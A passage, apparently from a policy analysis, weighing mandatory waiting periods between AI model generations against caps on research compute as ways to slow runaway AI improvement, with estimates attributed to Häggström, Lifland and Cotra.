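These delays are estimates with wide uncertainty, from one group's model of a process that nobody has observed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations separate the start of runaway improvement from extremely capable AI. Even if all research stopped for a 14-day wait at each generation, the waits would add only 84 days.

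The details of the rule could reduce the effect further. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model. A company could instead start the waiting period only when it finishes what it considers a new frontier model. If a few more weeks of RL then pushed an existing model past a threshold for some research skill, the company might be able to use that skill without waiting.

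The AI Futures Project considers longer waits promising but prefers to limit the compute that companies use for AI research. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, cutting experimental compute to a quarter would halve the rate of algorithmic progress, and AI would have to supply four times as much research labour to make up for it. If a lack of experiments limits progress more strictly than she assumes, extra labour could not make up the loss at all. A cap would also apply from the start, so regulators would not need to predict which training run would supply the missing ability.
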